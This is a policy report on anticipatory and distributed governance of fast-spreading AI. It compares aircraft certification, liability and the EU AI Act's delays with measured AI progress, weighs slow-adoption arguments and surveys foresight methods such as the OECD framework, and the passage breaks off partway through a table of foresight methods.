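# Anticipatory and Distributed Governance of Fast, Globally Deployed Digital Technologies

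## What are anticipatory and distributed governance, and what would they add to?

Anticipatory governance means building the capacity to foresee a technology's possible effects and to act while people can still steer it. Distributed oversight means monitoring and correction by many partly independent bodies instead of one regulator. Writers on technology policy often pair the two with public participation in decisions, and much of that writing now concerns artificial intelligence (AI). All three are proposed additions to statutes, licensing, technical standards, inspection and liability (the "existing mechanisms" from here on). These mechanisms developed around factories, drugs, cars and aircraft, and they would stay in force.

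The AI debate is mostly about general-purpose models. A general-purpose model is a single trained system that handles many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software, and that other firms can build into their own products. For example, Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023) describes how Microsoft put OpenAI's ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers.

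### The existing mechanisms: how an aircraft is governed

Aircraft are a good example because all the existing mechanisms apply to them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates them under powers granted by acts of Congress. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the approval of a new aircraft into seven phases, and their order matters.

Before official flight tests of an aircraft begin, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on what counts as passing. The FAA first sets the "certification basis", the rules that the particular design must meet. If the design has unusual features, the agency can write special conditions, grant an exemption, or accept a different measure that gives equal safety. The manufacturer then drafts a certification plan naming the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance with each regulation, and the FAA decides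 whether each method is sound and what result is acceptable.

The manufacturer then tests the aircraft before sale, flying it, gathering performance data and correcting faults, while the FAA inspects the prototypes and oversees the flight tests. If the results satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

An aircraft with a sound design can still be built badly, so inspection also covers the factory and each aircraft. The FAA's *Production Certificates* describes an audit of the manufacturer's quality system; a firm that passes may build duplicates of the approved design. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness before it may fly, as the reference article *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* explains. Under the US regulations in the eCFR, an airworthiness approval certifies that the aircraft matches its approved design and is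 in a condition for safe operation.

When an aircraft crashes, investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, updates the annex; the thirteenth edition of ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024) replaced all earlier ones in November 2024. The investigation aims only to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame or liability, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention?* stresses. A country with a special interest, for instance because its citizens were on board, may appoint an expert who can visit the scene and receive the final report. That report sets out the facts, analysis, causes and safety recommendations. If it is not public within twelve months, the investigating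 state must issue an interim statement on every anniversary of the crash, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots. The article *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* says investigators get the chance to review crucial evidence because the system is independent and does not apportion blame.

Courts assign blame through liability law. Injured passengers and bereaved families can sue the manufacturer or the airline, and a judge or jury decides whether the company must pay.

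### Rules that act before harm and rules that act after it

Economists call standards, tests and inspections *ex ante* rules because they apply before anyone is hurt. Liability applies afterwards, so it is *ex post*. The two categories overlap, however. Accident investigations follow a crash but produce advice for later designs, and manufacturers that expect to pay damages have a reason to take care long before any crash.

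Why have both? Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that decide which works better for a given risk:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the danger
- whether the party at fault could pay in full for the harm
- whether victims would sue at all
- what each system costs to run

Liability works fairly well for air crashes, because the victims know at once that something went wrong and whose aircraft it was. It works badly when a pollutant causes illness twenty years later, because the victims may never connect the illness with the factory that released it, and the factory's owner may no longer exist.

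In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators lack perfect information and firms discount damages they may never have to pay. Using both is generally better. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a related result for negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by not taking enough care. They found that negligence rules alone produce inefficient outcomes under uncertainty, and that rules set in advance can correct them. These results come from economic models, not measurements of real accident rates, but they state precisely an idea that the newer proposals borrow, that one mechanism can make up for a known weakness in another.

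### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The product may change while regulators write the standard, manufacturers run the tests, and courts hear the cases. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) uses the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the rules and institutions that govern it. Marchant's chapter in that volume gives two causes: lawmakers tend to write statutes as if technology would stand still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react.

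When a US federal appeals court ruled on the antitrust case against Microsoft in 2001, for example, the judges were assessing conduct that was six years old, and remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The software in dispute was by then obsolete. The court had the power to act, but any remedy would apply to a market that had already changed.

Some people also defend the law's slowness. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in 1967 that it was not the law's function to keep fully in step with science. Law gives people something stable to plan around, and a rule written too early can lock in an inferior design.

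David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why this happens. The effects of a technology only show once people deploy it widely and arrange their lives and businesses around it, and those people and businesses then have an interest in keeping it as it is.

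Early motoring in Britain shows how this happens. In October 1905 the trade paper Commercial Motor, in *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, printed an Automobile Club officer's view that dust was the chief cause of feeling against the motor car. The Automobile Club spoke for motorists, but farmers complained about dust too. In Hansard (1906), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister John Burns reports a steady stream of resolutions about it from local bodies. Few people drove, so Parliament could easily have required a driving test. By 1930 there was still no test, and 7,300 people died on British roads that year, according to Tes' *Wheels of change*, which describes the Road Traffic Act of 1930 as the first serious attempt at control.

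The two problems need different solutions. A faster legislature would narrow the gap that Marchant describes, but it would do nothing about the ignorance in Collingridge's early stage, and it could make matters worse by acting sooner on less knowledge.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge offered remedies for his dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, such as a system of many small units rather than a few very large ones. Aviation is also evidence against the bleakest reading of the dilemma, that control is hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats aviation as a success, with fatal accidents in long-term decline. The article explains that engineers can build in several layers of protection, designs are highly standardised, and competent organisations run the system, so lessons from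 one failure reach everyone else. But it adds that knowledge of such systems is poorest just after a major innovation and improves as people gain experience with a stable design, which matters for any fast-moving technology.

### Three proposed complements

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes anticipatory governance as the institutional capacity to manage an emerging technology while intervention can still be effective. Its main tool is strategic foresight, the structured study of several plausible futures in order to prepare decisions. Practitioners scan for weak early signals, analyse trends and write scenarios, but do not try to predict which future will happen. A ministry that has already worked out who would suffer if a product spread quickly, and which of its powers it would then use, does not have to start that work when the first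 signs appear. Approaches range from estimating the probability of particular risks to open-ended exercises in imagining what people would want. The OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* sets out one framework for governments.

Extra time is of little use to a regulator that cannot see what is happening. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) says that governments and researchers have poor access to the algorithms social media companies use to promote content, which leaves the regulator "operating in the dark". Distributed oversight is meant to involve more people in watching for problems. They include third-party assessors, which are bodies outside the developer that test, audit or review its models or safety practices, and anyone who files an incident report, which is a record of harm or near-harm from which others can learn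 or act. Brookings proposes giving academics, government and civil society groups access to AI models so that they can track new threats. The introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues gives another reason to involve outsiders, warning that concentrated research can narrow a specialist's view and that outsiders notice wider implications.

The reviewers' independence matters a great deal, because ten reviewers who all rely on the developer's own test results are in effect one reviewer. Political scientists have a broader theory of arrangements with several centres of decision, called polycentric governance. Aviation already has a modest version of the idea, since crash investigations can include experts from several countries, and they leave questions of fault to the courts.

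Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, but how much risk people should bear, and for whose benefit, is a question of values that better information would not settle. People who have to live with the answer may reject it if they had no say. A participatory process gives members of the public a structured part in the decision. One common form is the mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. Participation mainly offers legitimacy, meaning good grounds for people to accept a decision even when they would have chosen otherwise. It may also bring knowledge. The OECD notes that affected communities can contribute facts and ways of framing the problem that officials lack. Aircraft certification involves very little public participation. Its seven phases divide every task between the manufacturer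 and the FAA, and the public's main chance to take part comes earlier, when an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments.

It is more useful to treat these ideas separately, although authors often present them together. Ojanen and colleagues include engagement with citizens in their account of anticipatory governance, and Chatham House asks for a model that is "anticipatory and inclusive." But Genus and Stirling, describing the related movement for responsible innovation, list anticipation and deliberation with the public as separate aims. A government can adopt one without the others. It can set up a foresight unit staffed entirely by civil servants, require outside audits without studying the future, or convene a citizens' panel on a technology that a single agency oversees. So evidence that a citizens' panel changed a policy doesn't show whether foresight works, and a good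 record for outside audits isn't evidence for either foresight or citizens' panels.

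## Why might rules built for industrial technologies fail for AI?

Aircraft certification works because the aircraft in service matches the one the manufacturer tested. It flies between countries whose authorities can ground it, and when a part fails, investigators can usually find the cause from the wreckage. Most existing mechanisms need similar conditions. People learn little from testing a product before sale if it changes afterwards. A licence is effective only where the authority that issues it can stop sales, and liability depends on victims being able to trace an injury to whoever caused it.

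Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that traditional regulatory models suit "static, predictable technologies" and that AI is making them obsolete. This is the strong version of the thesis, and the evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

### The product stays as tested

Engineers design an aircraft's functions one by one, but developers of large AI models train a model on a great deal of data and then find out what it can do. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that people often discover a model's abilities only after its release. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a model that fails at the task in testing may still succeed in a slightly different setting or after someone has improved it. GPT-4, for example,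 could not act on the world by itself, but people soon connected it to other software that let it browse the web and design and run chemistry experiments.

A system can also become riskier when someone uses it for a different purpose. Currie and colleagues give the example of a company repurposing a customer-service chatbot for mental-health advice. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that companies also respond to the legal categories, for instance by splitting a product into modules or rebranding it so that it no longer counts as high-risk. Paz bases this argument on the theory of complex systems and gives no figures for how often it happens.

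Some legal definitions depend on what the maker intends. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has special rules for safety components. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a system performs a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This definition works for a sensor that stops a saw blade, but the provider of a general-purpose model may not know what its customers will build with it.

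Still, AI differs less from industrial products than some descriptions suggest. Most language models on the market do not keep learning while people use them, although Currie and colleagues write that AI systems "evolve dynamically", which could suggest that they do. The parameters of these models, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. An authority could ask for a new test each time, much as aviation authorities approve modifications to a certified aircraft. Uses that no regulator assessed are not unique to AI either, since doctors have long prescribed approved drugs for such purposes. The frequency of new versions is a harder problem for regulating AI.

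### How fast the versions arrive

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes the Act as the world's first comprehensive law on AI. The Act bans a few practices, places strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications and scoring credit, and leaves most other systems largely alone. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The first bans have applied since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of the rest since August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

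But the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

| Date | The AI Act | Models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is OpenAI's newest general language model |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | Legislators are still working on the text | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, then GPT-4 |
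| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o is OpenAI's leading model |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| February to April 2026 | Legislators negotiate the postponement | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, then Claude Mythos Preview two months later |
| July to September 2026 | The Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties | Anthropic publishes a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
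| December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses such as hiring | – |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI inside regulated products | – |

Employers that use AI to sort job applications will not have to meet the high-risk duties until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This is a better measure of change than model names, since companies can number their products however they like. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the results, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models, against seven months in METR's original estimate. During the sixteen months by which the Omnibus postponed the hiring rules, task length would grow about 24-fold at the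 faster rate and about fivefold at the slower one. The trend covers only coding, on which the developers concentrate, and the commentary warns that it could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose.

Progress may have sped up further at Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, using Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews with its staff.

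Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) traces the figure to Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considers that share substantially uncertain.

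The estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well it applies to messier work. The popular version, as AP (2026) summarised it, is that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which is a broader claim than what METR measured.

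Readers can't check the strongest evidence that AI progress is accelerating, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts that jump at roughly eight index points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Only the data on Anthropic's unreleased models favour a general acceleration. A regulator who watched only the products on sale would have had trouble telling a single jump from a lasting change of pace.

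In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment, works out what a doubling would imply. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving at two to three times their old rate. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally and output rises with the square root of each. With the same computing power, doubling the output therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy discoveries run out sooner.

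If better AI speeds up research again, the pace will keep rising while lawmakers debate legislation. The model is rough, and its inputs are uncertain. But on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing the models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than what current models had shown. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This creates a difficulty for compute thresholds, which lawmakers define by the number of operations used to train a model.

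The EU's slowness has more ordinary causes. The easiest way for a company to show that it complies is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical document that brings a legal presumption of conformity. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the legislators cite the late standards and the national authorities' slowness in setting up their side of the system. AI may be unusually hard to standardise, but committees also miss deadlines for stable products.

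The slowness also had one benefit, because it gave legislators time to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added it during the negotiations, and Currie and colleagues connect the EU's attention to these models with the release of ChatGPT.

### It is sold inside a jurisdiction

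The law's formal reach is hardly a problem. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the AI Act, shows that the Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Foreign car makers have long faced similar rules.

AI is harder to inspect than industrial technologies. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that companies outside the EU develop most frontier AI. EU inspectors cannot easily visit those companies' laboratories, and customs officers can stop a shipment of faulty toys but not a model published as a file that anyone can copy. CFG adds that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a bargaining tactic, and it expects AI companies to do this more.

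Simultaneous release also removes an unplanned safeguard. Drugs often reached different countries at different times, so one country could learn from harm in another. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It had not yet gone on general sale in the United States when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in 1961, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, was still holding up its approval. When a chatbot launches in a hundred countries on the same day, none of them gets an early warning from the others, and the gaps between national authorities matter more.

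### Harm shows soon and near its cause

A bursting boiler injures people nearby immediately, but Paz argues that harm from AI is often delayed and can surface far from the system that produced it. If a hiring tool slightly favours some applicants, each rejected person sees one rejection, and the pattern shows only across thousands of decisions. The Commission points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to prove, even for someone who suspects it.

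How much does delay matter? Suppose the number of users doubles every d months, harm becomes visible after L months, and a response takes R months more. By the time anyone acts, the number of people exposed has grown by a factor of

2^((L + R)/d)

Suppose L = 24 months and R = 36 months, for a total of five years. If use doubles every year (d = 12), exposure reaches 32 times its starting level in that time. If use doubles every five years (d = 60), exposure only doubles, even though the institutions are just as slow. These numbers are illustrative, but a 36-month response is plausible, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

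In this example, noticing harm a month sooner helps as much as responding to it a month faster. If use doubles every year and a government responds in 12 months instead of 36, use grows 8-fold before the response rather than 32-fold. About half of all use in the five years falls in the last year, so acting even a few months sooner prevents a lot of exposure.

The number of users cannot keep doubling indefinitely. A product that already has a tenth of its eventual users can grow at most tenfold, however long the delay, and a service with 300 million users cannot grow 32-fold because there aren't enough people. Even a large increase in users may lead to few injuries if only one user in a million is harmed, and that rate may fall as developers fix faults.

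For some harms, the total time people spend exposed is a better measure than the number exposed on the final day. Over the five years, yearly doubling gives about nine times as much total exposure as a constant number of users would, while doubling every five years gives about 1.4 times as much. This difference is smaller than the one in users on the final day, 32 times the starting number against 2, but still large.

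Industrial regulation has coped badly with delay before. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described the harmful effects of asbestos dust in an official report in 1898. In 1930 two other inspectors, Merewether and Price, reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined. Regulations followed in 1931, but they covered dusty parts of manufacturing and left out most people who handled the finished material. British use was heaviest between about 1950 and 1980. The government banned the last type, white asbestos, in 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure, so people kept dying of it long after the ban.

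AI is not the first technology whose harm arrives late. Asbestos shows that noticing the harm isn't enough, since a century passed between Deane's warning and the full ban. Slow growth gave no protection, because the increase in use before anyone acts depends on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. If use of a material doubles every ten years and fifty years pass before anyone acts, use grows 32-fold. If use doubles every year, the same growth takes five years, which is a normal delay for a legislature. Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison with climate change, which took decades to acknowledge and confront, and warn that decades could be too long for AI. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has raised a related worry about late evidence.

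### Is adoption really that fast?

The calculation is only as accurate as the value of d, which some critics think is large for the most important uses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products that firms build with it, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products.

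A set of slides by Narayanan lists "speed limits" on AI's development and spread. Researchers herd towards the same ideas, and a model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough for a product. Users have to learn to use the product, safety concerns cause delays, and eventually organisations, laws and norms have to change. Self-driving cars took decades, and the slides compare AI's spread with the electrification of factories, where owners had to reorganise their businesses around the new power source.

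METR's estimate doesn't refute this, because benchmark scores measure the first stage, and hospitals won't reorganise their wards twice as fast just because models improve twice as fast. For AI in hospitals, regulators may well have the time that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

But some uses escape most of these limits. A teenager doesn't need to restructure an organisation to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The EU's legislators used the Omnibus to ban such "nudification" systems, which they said had come into widespread use since the original Act was adopted. AI research is another exception. Anthropic's engineers are among the first users of its models, so there is little distance between inventor and customer. If METR's guess of 80% is roughly right, AI is already changing the pace of work there.

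*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since many fast processes look slow in the beginning. But slow processes do too, so a gradual start is weak evidence for either side.

### Existing law may already apply

In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook thought that general legal principles would serve for the internet, and he compared a special law for computer networks to a "law of the horse". Courts hear cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, and lawyers handle these cases with general rules, such as those on contracts and negligence. Currie and colleagues reject this view for AI on the ground that digital systems were comparatively rudimentary when Easterbrook wrote, though one of their own examples supports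 him.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 EU law with no provisions specific to chatbots. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, gave people too little information, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost immediately. It restored the service at the end of April 2023, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to their data being used for training, and an age check.

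General law worked quickly in this case. An authority without an AI statute obtained changes within about a month from a foreign company whose product spread over the web, which shows that national borders still matter online. Currie and colleagues nevertheless present the case as an example of the pacing problem, because the authorities acted only after the product had spread. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on the harm. The GDPR gave the Garante power over personal data, but that power would have been of little use against a dangerous ability in the model. The penalty also took much longer than the order. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

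The Commission responds to the general-law argument by saying that existing legislation gives some protection but cannot deal with AI's particular difficulties, such as decisions that nobody can explain. This is largely a problem of proof. Discrimination law already forbids employers to reject people for their ethnicity, whatever tool they use, but a rejected applicant may be unable to show why they were rejected. A duty to keep records and explain decisions would help that applicant use the older law, which would stay in place.

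Laws that name particular technologies have to be amended when they leave one out. The AI Act's original list of banned practices did not include nudification systems, so legislators had to add them, and the new ban has applied only since 2 December 2026. The legislators acknowledge in the preamble that the same conduct may already break other laws, including criminal law. The ban adds duties for the company that supplies the system. Even if the company did not build the system for this purpose, it must take reasonable measures against foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that comes to light. Such duties continue after the product goes on sale, so they do not depend on the product staying as it was when tested.

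### Delay by choice

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties and linking their new start date to the readiness of standards and other support. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators set fixed dates instead. Late standards made a postponement attractive, but the legislators still chose how long it would last. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, sees the changes as a sign of a growing political debate about innovation, competitiveness and public protection. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains that Brussels made mostly cosmetic changes and bought itself time.

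Others defend waiting as sensible policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new safety laws against catastrophic harm would be premature because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, finds that this claim matters more to lawyers than their claim about slow adoption. CFG wants governments to move faster but shares some of Narayanan and Kapoor's concern. It warns that the AI Act could lock institutions into a path that does not match how AI actually develops.

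Bengio and colleagues take the opposite view, that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Nobody has measured the consequences of either. Much depends on whether people can undo the harm. Waiting for better evidence does very little harm if a chatbot gives bad restaurant advice, but the harm from waiting grows quickly if the damage is permanent and use doubles every year. Collingridge's dilemma is then harder to resolve, because acting early still means acting on poor knowledge.

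### The part of the thesis that survives

A single test before sale is weak evidence about a general-purpose AI model because testers miss abilities, customers add tools, and the developer soon replaces the version that passed. Use may also multiply while courts and legislatures wait for visible harm. Industrial-era law can still work, however. Italy's data protection authority used a statute older than ChatGPT to get the product changed, and much of the AI Act's delay comes from missing standards and political bargaining rather than from obsolete rules.

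This narrower claim is strongest for harms that one person can cause with a widely available model, and for the use of AI to speed up research inside the frontier developers. It is weakest where AI has to spread through hospitals, schools and other large organisations. To be useful, anticipatory governance and distributed oversight would have to shorten L or R, by spotting trouble sooner or having a response ready when it appears.

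## How does anticipatory governance work in practice?

Foresight consists mostly of surveys, workshops and reports. It can speed up a government's response only if someone with the power to act uses the results.

### From assessing technology to steering it

From 1974 to 1995, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment advised US lawmakers on the likely effects of new technologies. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, saw two weaknesses in this kind of office. It usually began a study only after a political trigger, and it worked far from the laboratories. Researchers had often made the important choices before the advice arrived.

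Guston and Sarewitz, two American scholars of science policy, wanted social scientists to work alongside engineers from the start. They used nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, to show how four activities would run side by side:

- studying how people responded to similar technologies in the past
- mapping which laboratories are working on what
- tracking media coverage and public attitudes as they change
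- bringing researchers and members of the public together to work through possible effects

One of Guston and Sarewitz's examples is a crystal with tiny pores that could be released into dirty air to trap pollution. People would probably worry about breathing the crystals in, and researchers who heard this worry early could change the design before any company had invested in it. Guston and Sarewitz also suggested testing their method by having researchers write down the future they expected, revise it with members of the public, and keep diaries or give interviews about their later decisions. An observer could then see whether the laboratory had moved towards the revised version. The article was a proposal, so it reports no results.

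The same article describes the spread of technology as largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance", but argues that good decisions don't require prediction. Building codes and emergency plans, for example, reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can forecast a particular hurricane far ahead. Guston and Sarewitz recommend small steps, close observation and frequent correction, and acknowledge that this works only where someone is monitoring the system well.

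Guston later adopted the phrase for this kind of preparation. *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2013) defines it as a "broad-based capacity extended through society", so it is not a job for governments alone. Its three parts are foresight, engagement and integration, which also appear in the subtitle of *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008). Foresight means exploring plausible futures, and engagement means bringing in the public and other affected groups. Integration means using the results of both in the research itself, so that scientists think about social effects while they can still change course.

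Integration is the hardest of the three to transfer to AI. The US government paid for much of the nanotechnology research, so it could make integration a condition of its grants. Frontier AI developers mostly pay for their own research, so an outside social scientist can join a training team only if the company agrees or a law requires it.

Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, developed a separate version for governments. *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades* (Fuerth and Faber, 2012) proposes changes to the White House and federal agencies that a president could make without new legislation. A summary from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, lists three: joining foresight to policy analysis, coordinating agencies around shared missions ("networked governance"), and using feedback to compare a policy's results with what officials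 expected.

Fuerth and Faber proposed four initiatives for foresight and eight for coordination, which suggests they thought the main difficulty was getting a large government to act on what some part of it already knows.

### Four reasons to imagine the future

Two groups can hold the same kind of workshop for different purposes. *Four approaches to anticipatory climate governance* (Muiderman, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 144 articles, mostly on climate and sustainability, and found four purposes.

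| Aim | View of the future | What people do now |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce risk | Analysts can estimate which futures are more probable | Experts and officials plan to avoid the dangerous ones |
| Prepare for uncertainty | Several futures are plausible, and nobody can rank them | Institutions build the capacity to adapt |
| Create alternatives | Different groups imagine very different futures | People form coalitions and work towards the future they want |
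| Question the visions | Every claim about the future affects politics today | Researchers ask who gets to imagine the future and who gains |

Suppose an education ministry is considering AI tutors. To reduce risk, it might estimate how many pupils will come to depend on them. To prepare for uncertainty, it would plan for excellent tutors, mediocre ones, and a foreign supplier that suddenly withdraws its service. To find alternatives, it would ask pupils, parents and teachers what kind of schooling they hope for. A critic with the fourth aim would ask why the ministry assumed AI tutors were coming, and whether the companies that sell them had encouraged that assumption.

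Ojanen and colleagues point out that many industry leaders describe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, as only years away and as the prize in a race. A government that accepts this description may reject a safety rule for fear of losing, even if nobody has shown that the race exists in that form.

Foresight exercises can narrow the range of options in a similar way. *Is anticipatory governance opening up or closing down future possibilities?*, by Muiderman, Vervoort and colleagues, examined climate-related exercises in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. According to Utrecht University's summary, *Closing down futures in the world's most vulnerable regions?*, the study found that dominant policy practices limit the scenarios people consider. The researchers also note that there is little empirical work on how such exercises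 shape decisions. Climate planning has used scenarios for decades, so the evidence for AI is unlikely to be better.

### The OECD's five elements

In 2024, the OECD published a framework for emerging technologies that combines several of these aims. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies the framework's five elements to AI, mostly using the OECD's own projects as examples.

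Governments and developers first agree on the **guiding values** a technology should respect, then build those values into its design. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles, updated in May 2024, include human rights, privacy and transparency. The OECD also runs a public catalogue of tools to help developers apply them.

**Strategic intelligence** means collecting and analysing information about where a technology is going. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses machine learning to find and classify news reports of harm or danger from AI. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that news reports probably give an incomplete and unrepresentative picture. A chatbot that insults a celebrity makes the news more easily than a hiring tool that rejects qualified people, so the monitor is likely to be weakest on the slow, scattered harms for which early warning matters most. The OECD plans to add court rulings and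 reports from the public.

**Stakeholder engagement** ranges from publishing information to consulting people and working with them as partners. The organiser of a consultation usually makes the final decision. Perset and colleagues advise governments to consult citizens only when their answers can still make a difference and officials have the time and money to use those answers.

**Agile regulation** covers rules that authorities can test and revise, along with technical standards and voluntary codes. In a regulatory sandbox, for example, a firm tries out a product under relaxed or tailored rules, typically for about six months.

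**International co-operation** has produced the most concrete result, a shared definition of an AI system. The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition in their laws or guidance, so regulators can at least tell whether their rules apply to the same products.

Perset and colleagues show that each element exists for AI, but not that any of them prevented harm or sped up a government's response. They describe many of the efforts as nascent.

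### What goes into a foresight exercise, and what comes out

Strategic intelligence is the part of anticipatory governance that most resembles looking into the future. Perset and colleagues describe four common methods, which differ in the material they use and what they produce for officials.

| Method | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | News, research papers and developments in neighbouring fields | Look for weak signals and for unlikely events with large effects | A list of developments to watch |
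| Scenarios | Important uncertainties and assumptions | Combine them into several stories and try out a policy in each | Policies that work in several futures, and the weak points of those that don't |
| Expert surveys | The judgements of chosen specialists | Put the same questions to everyone and compare the answers | Estimated dates or probabilities, and a map of disagreements |
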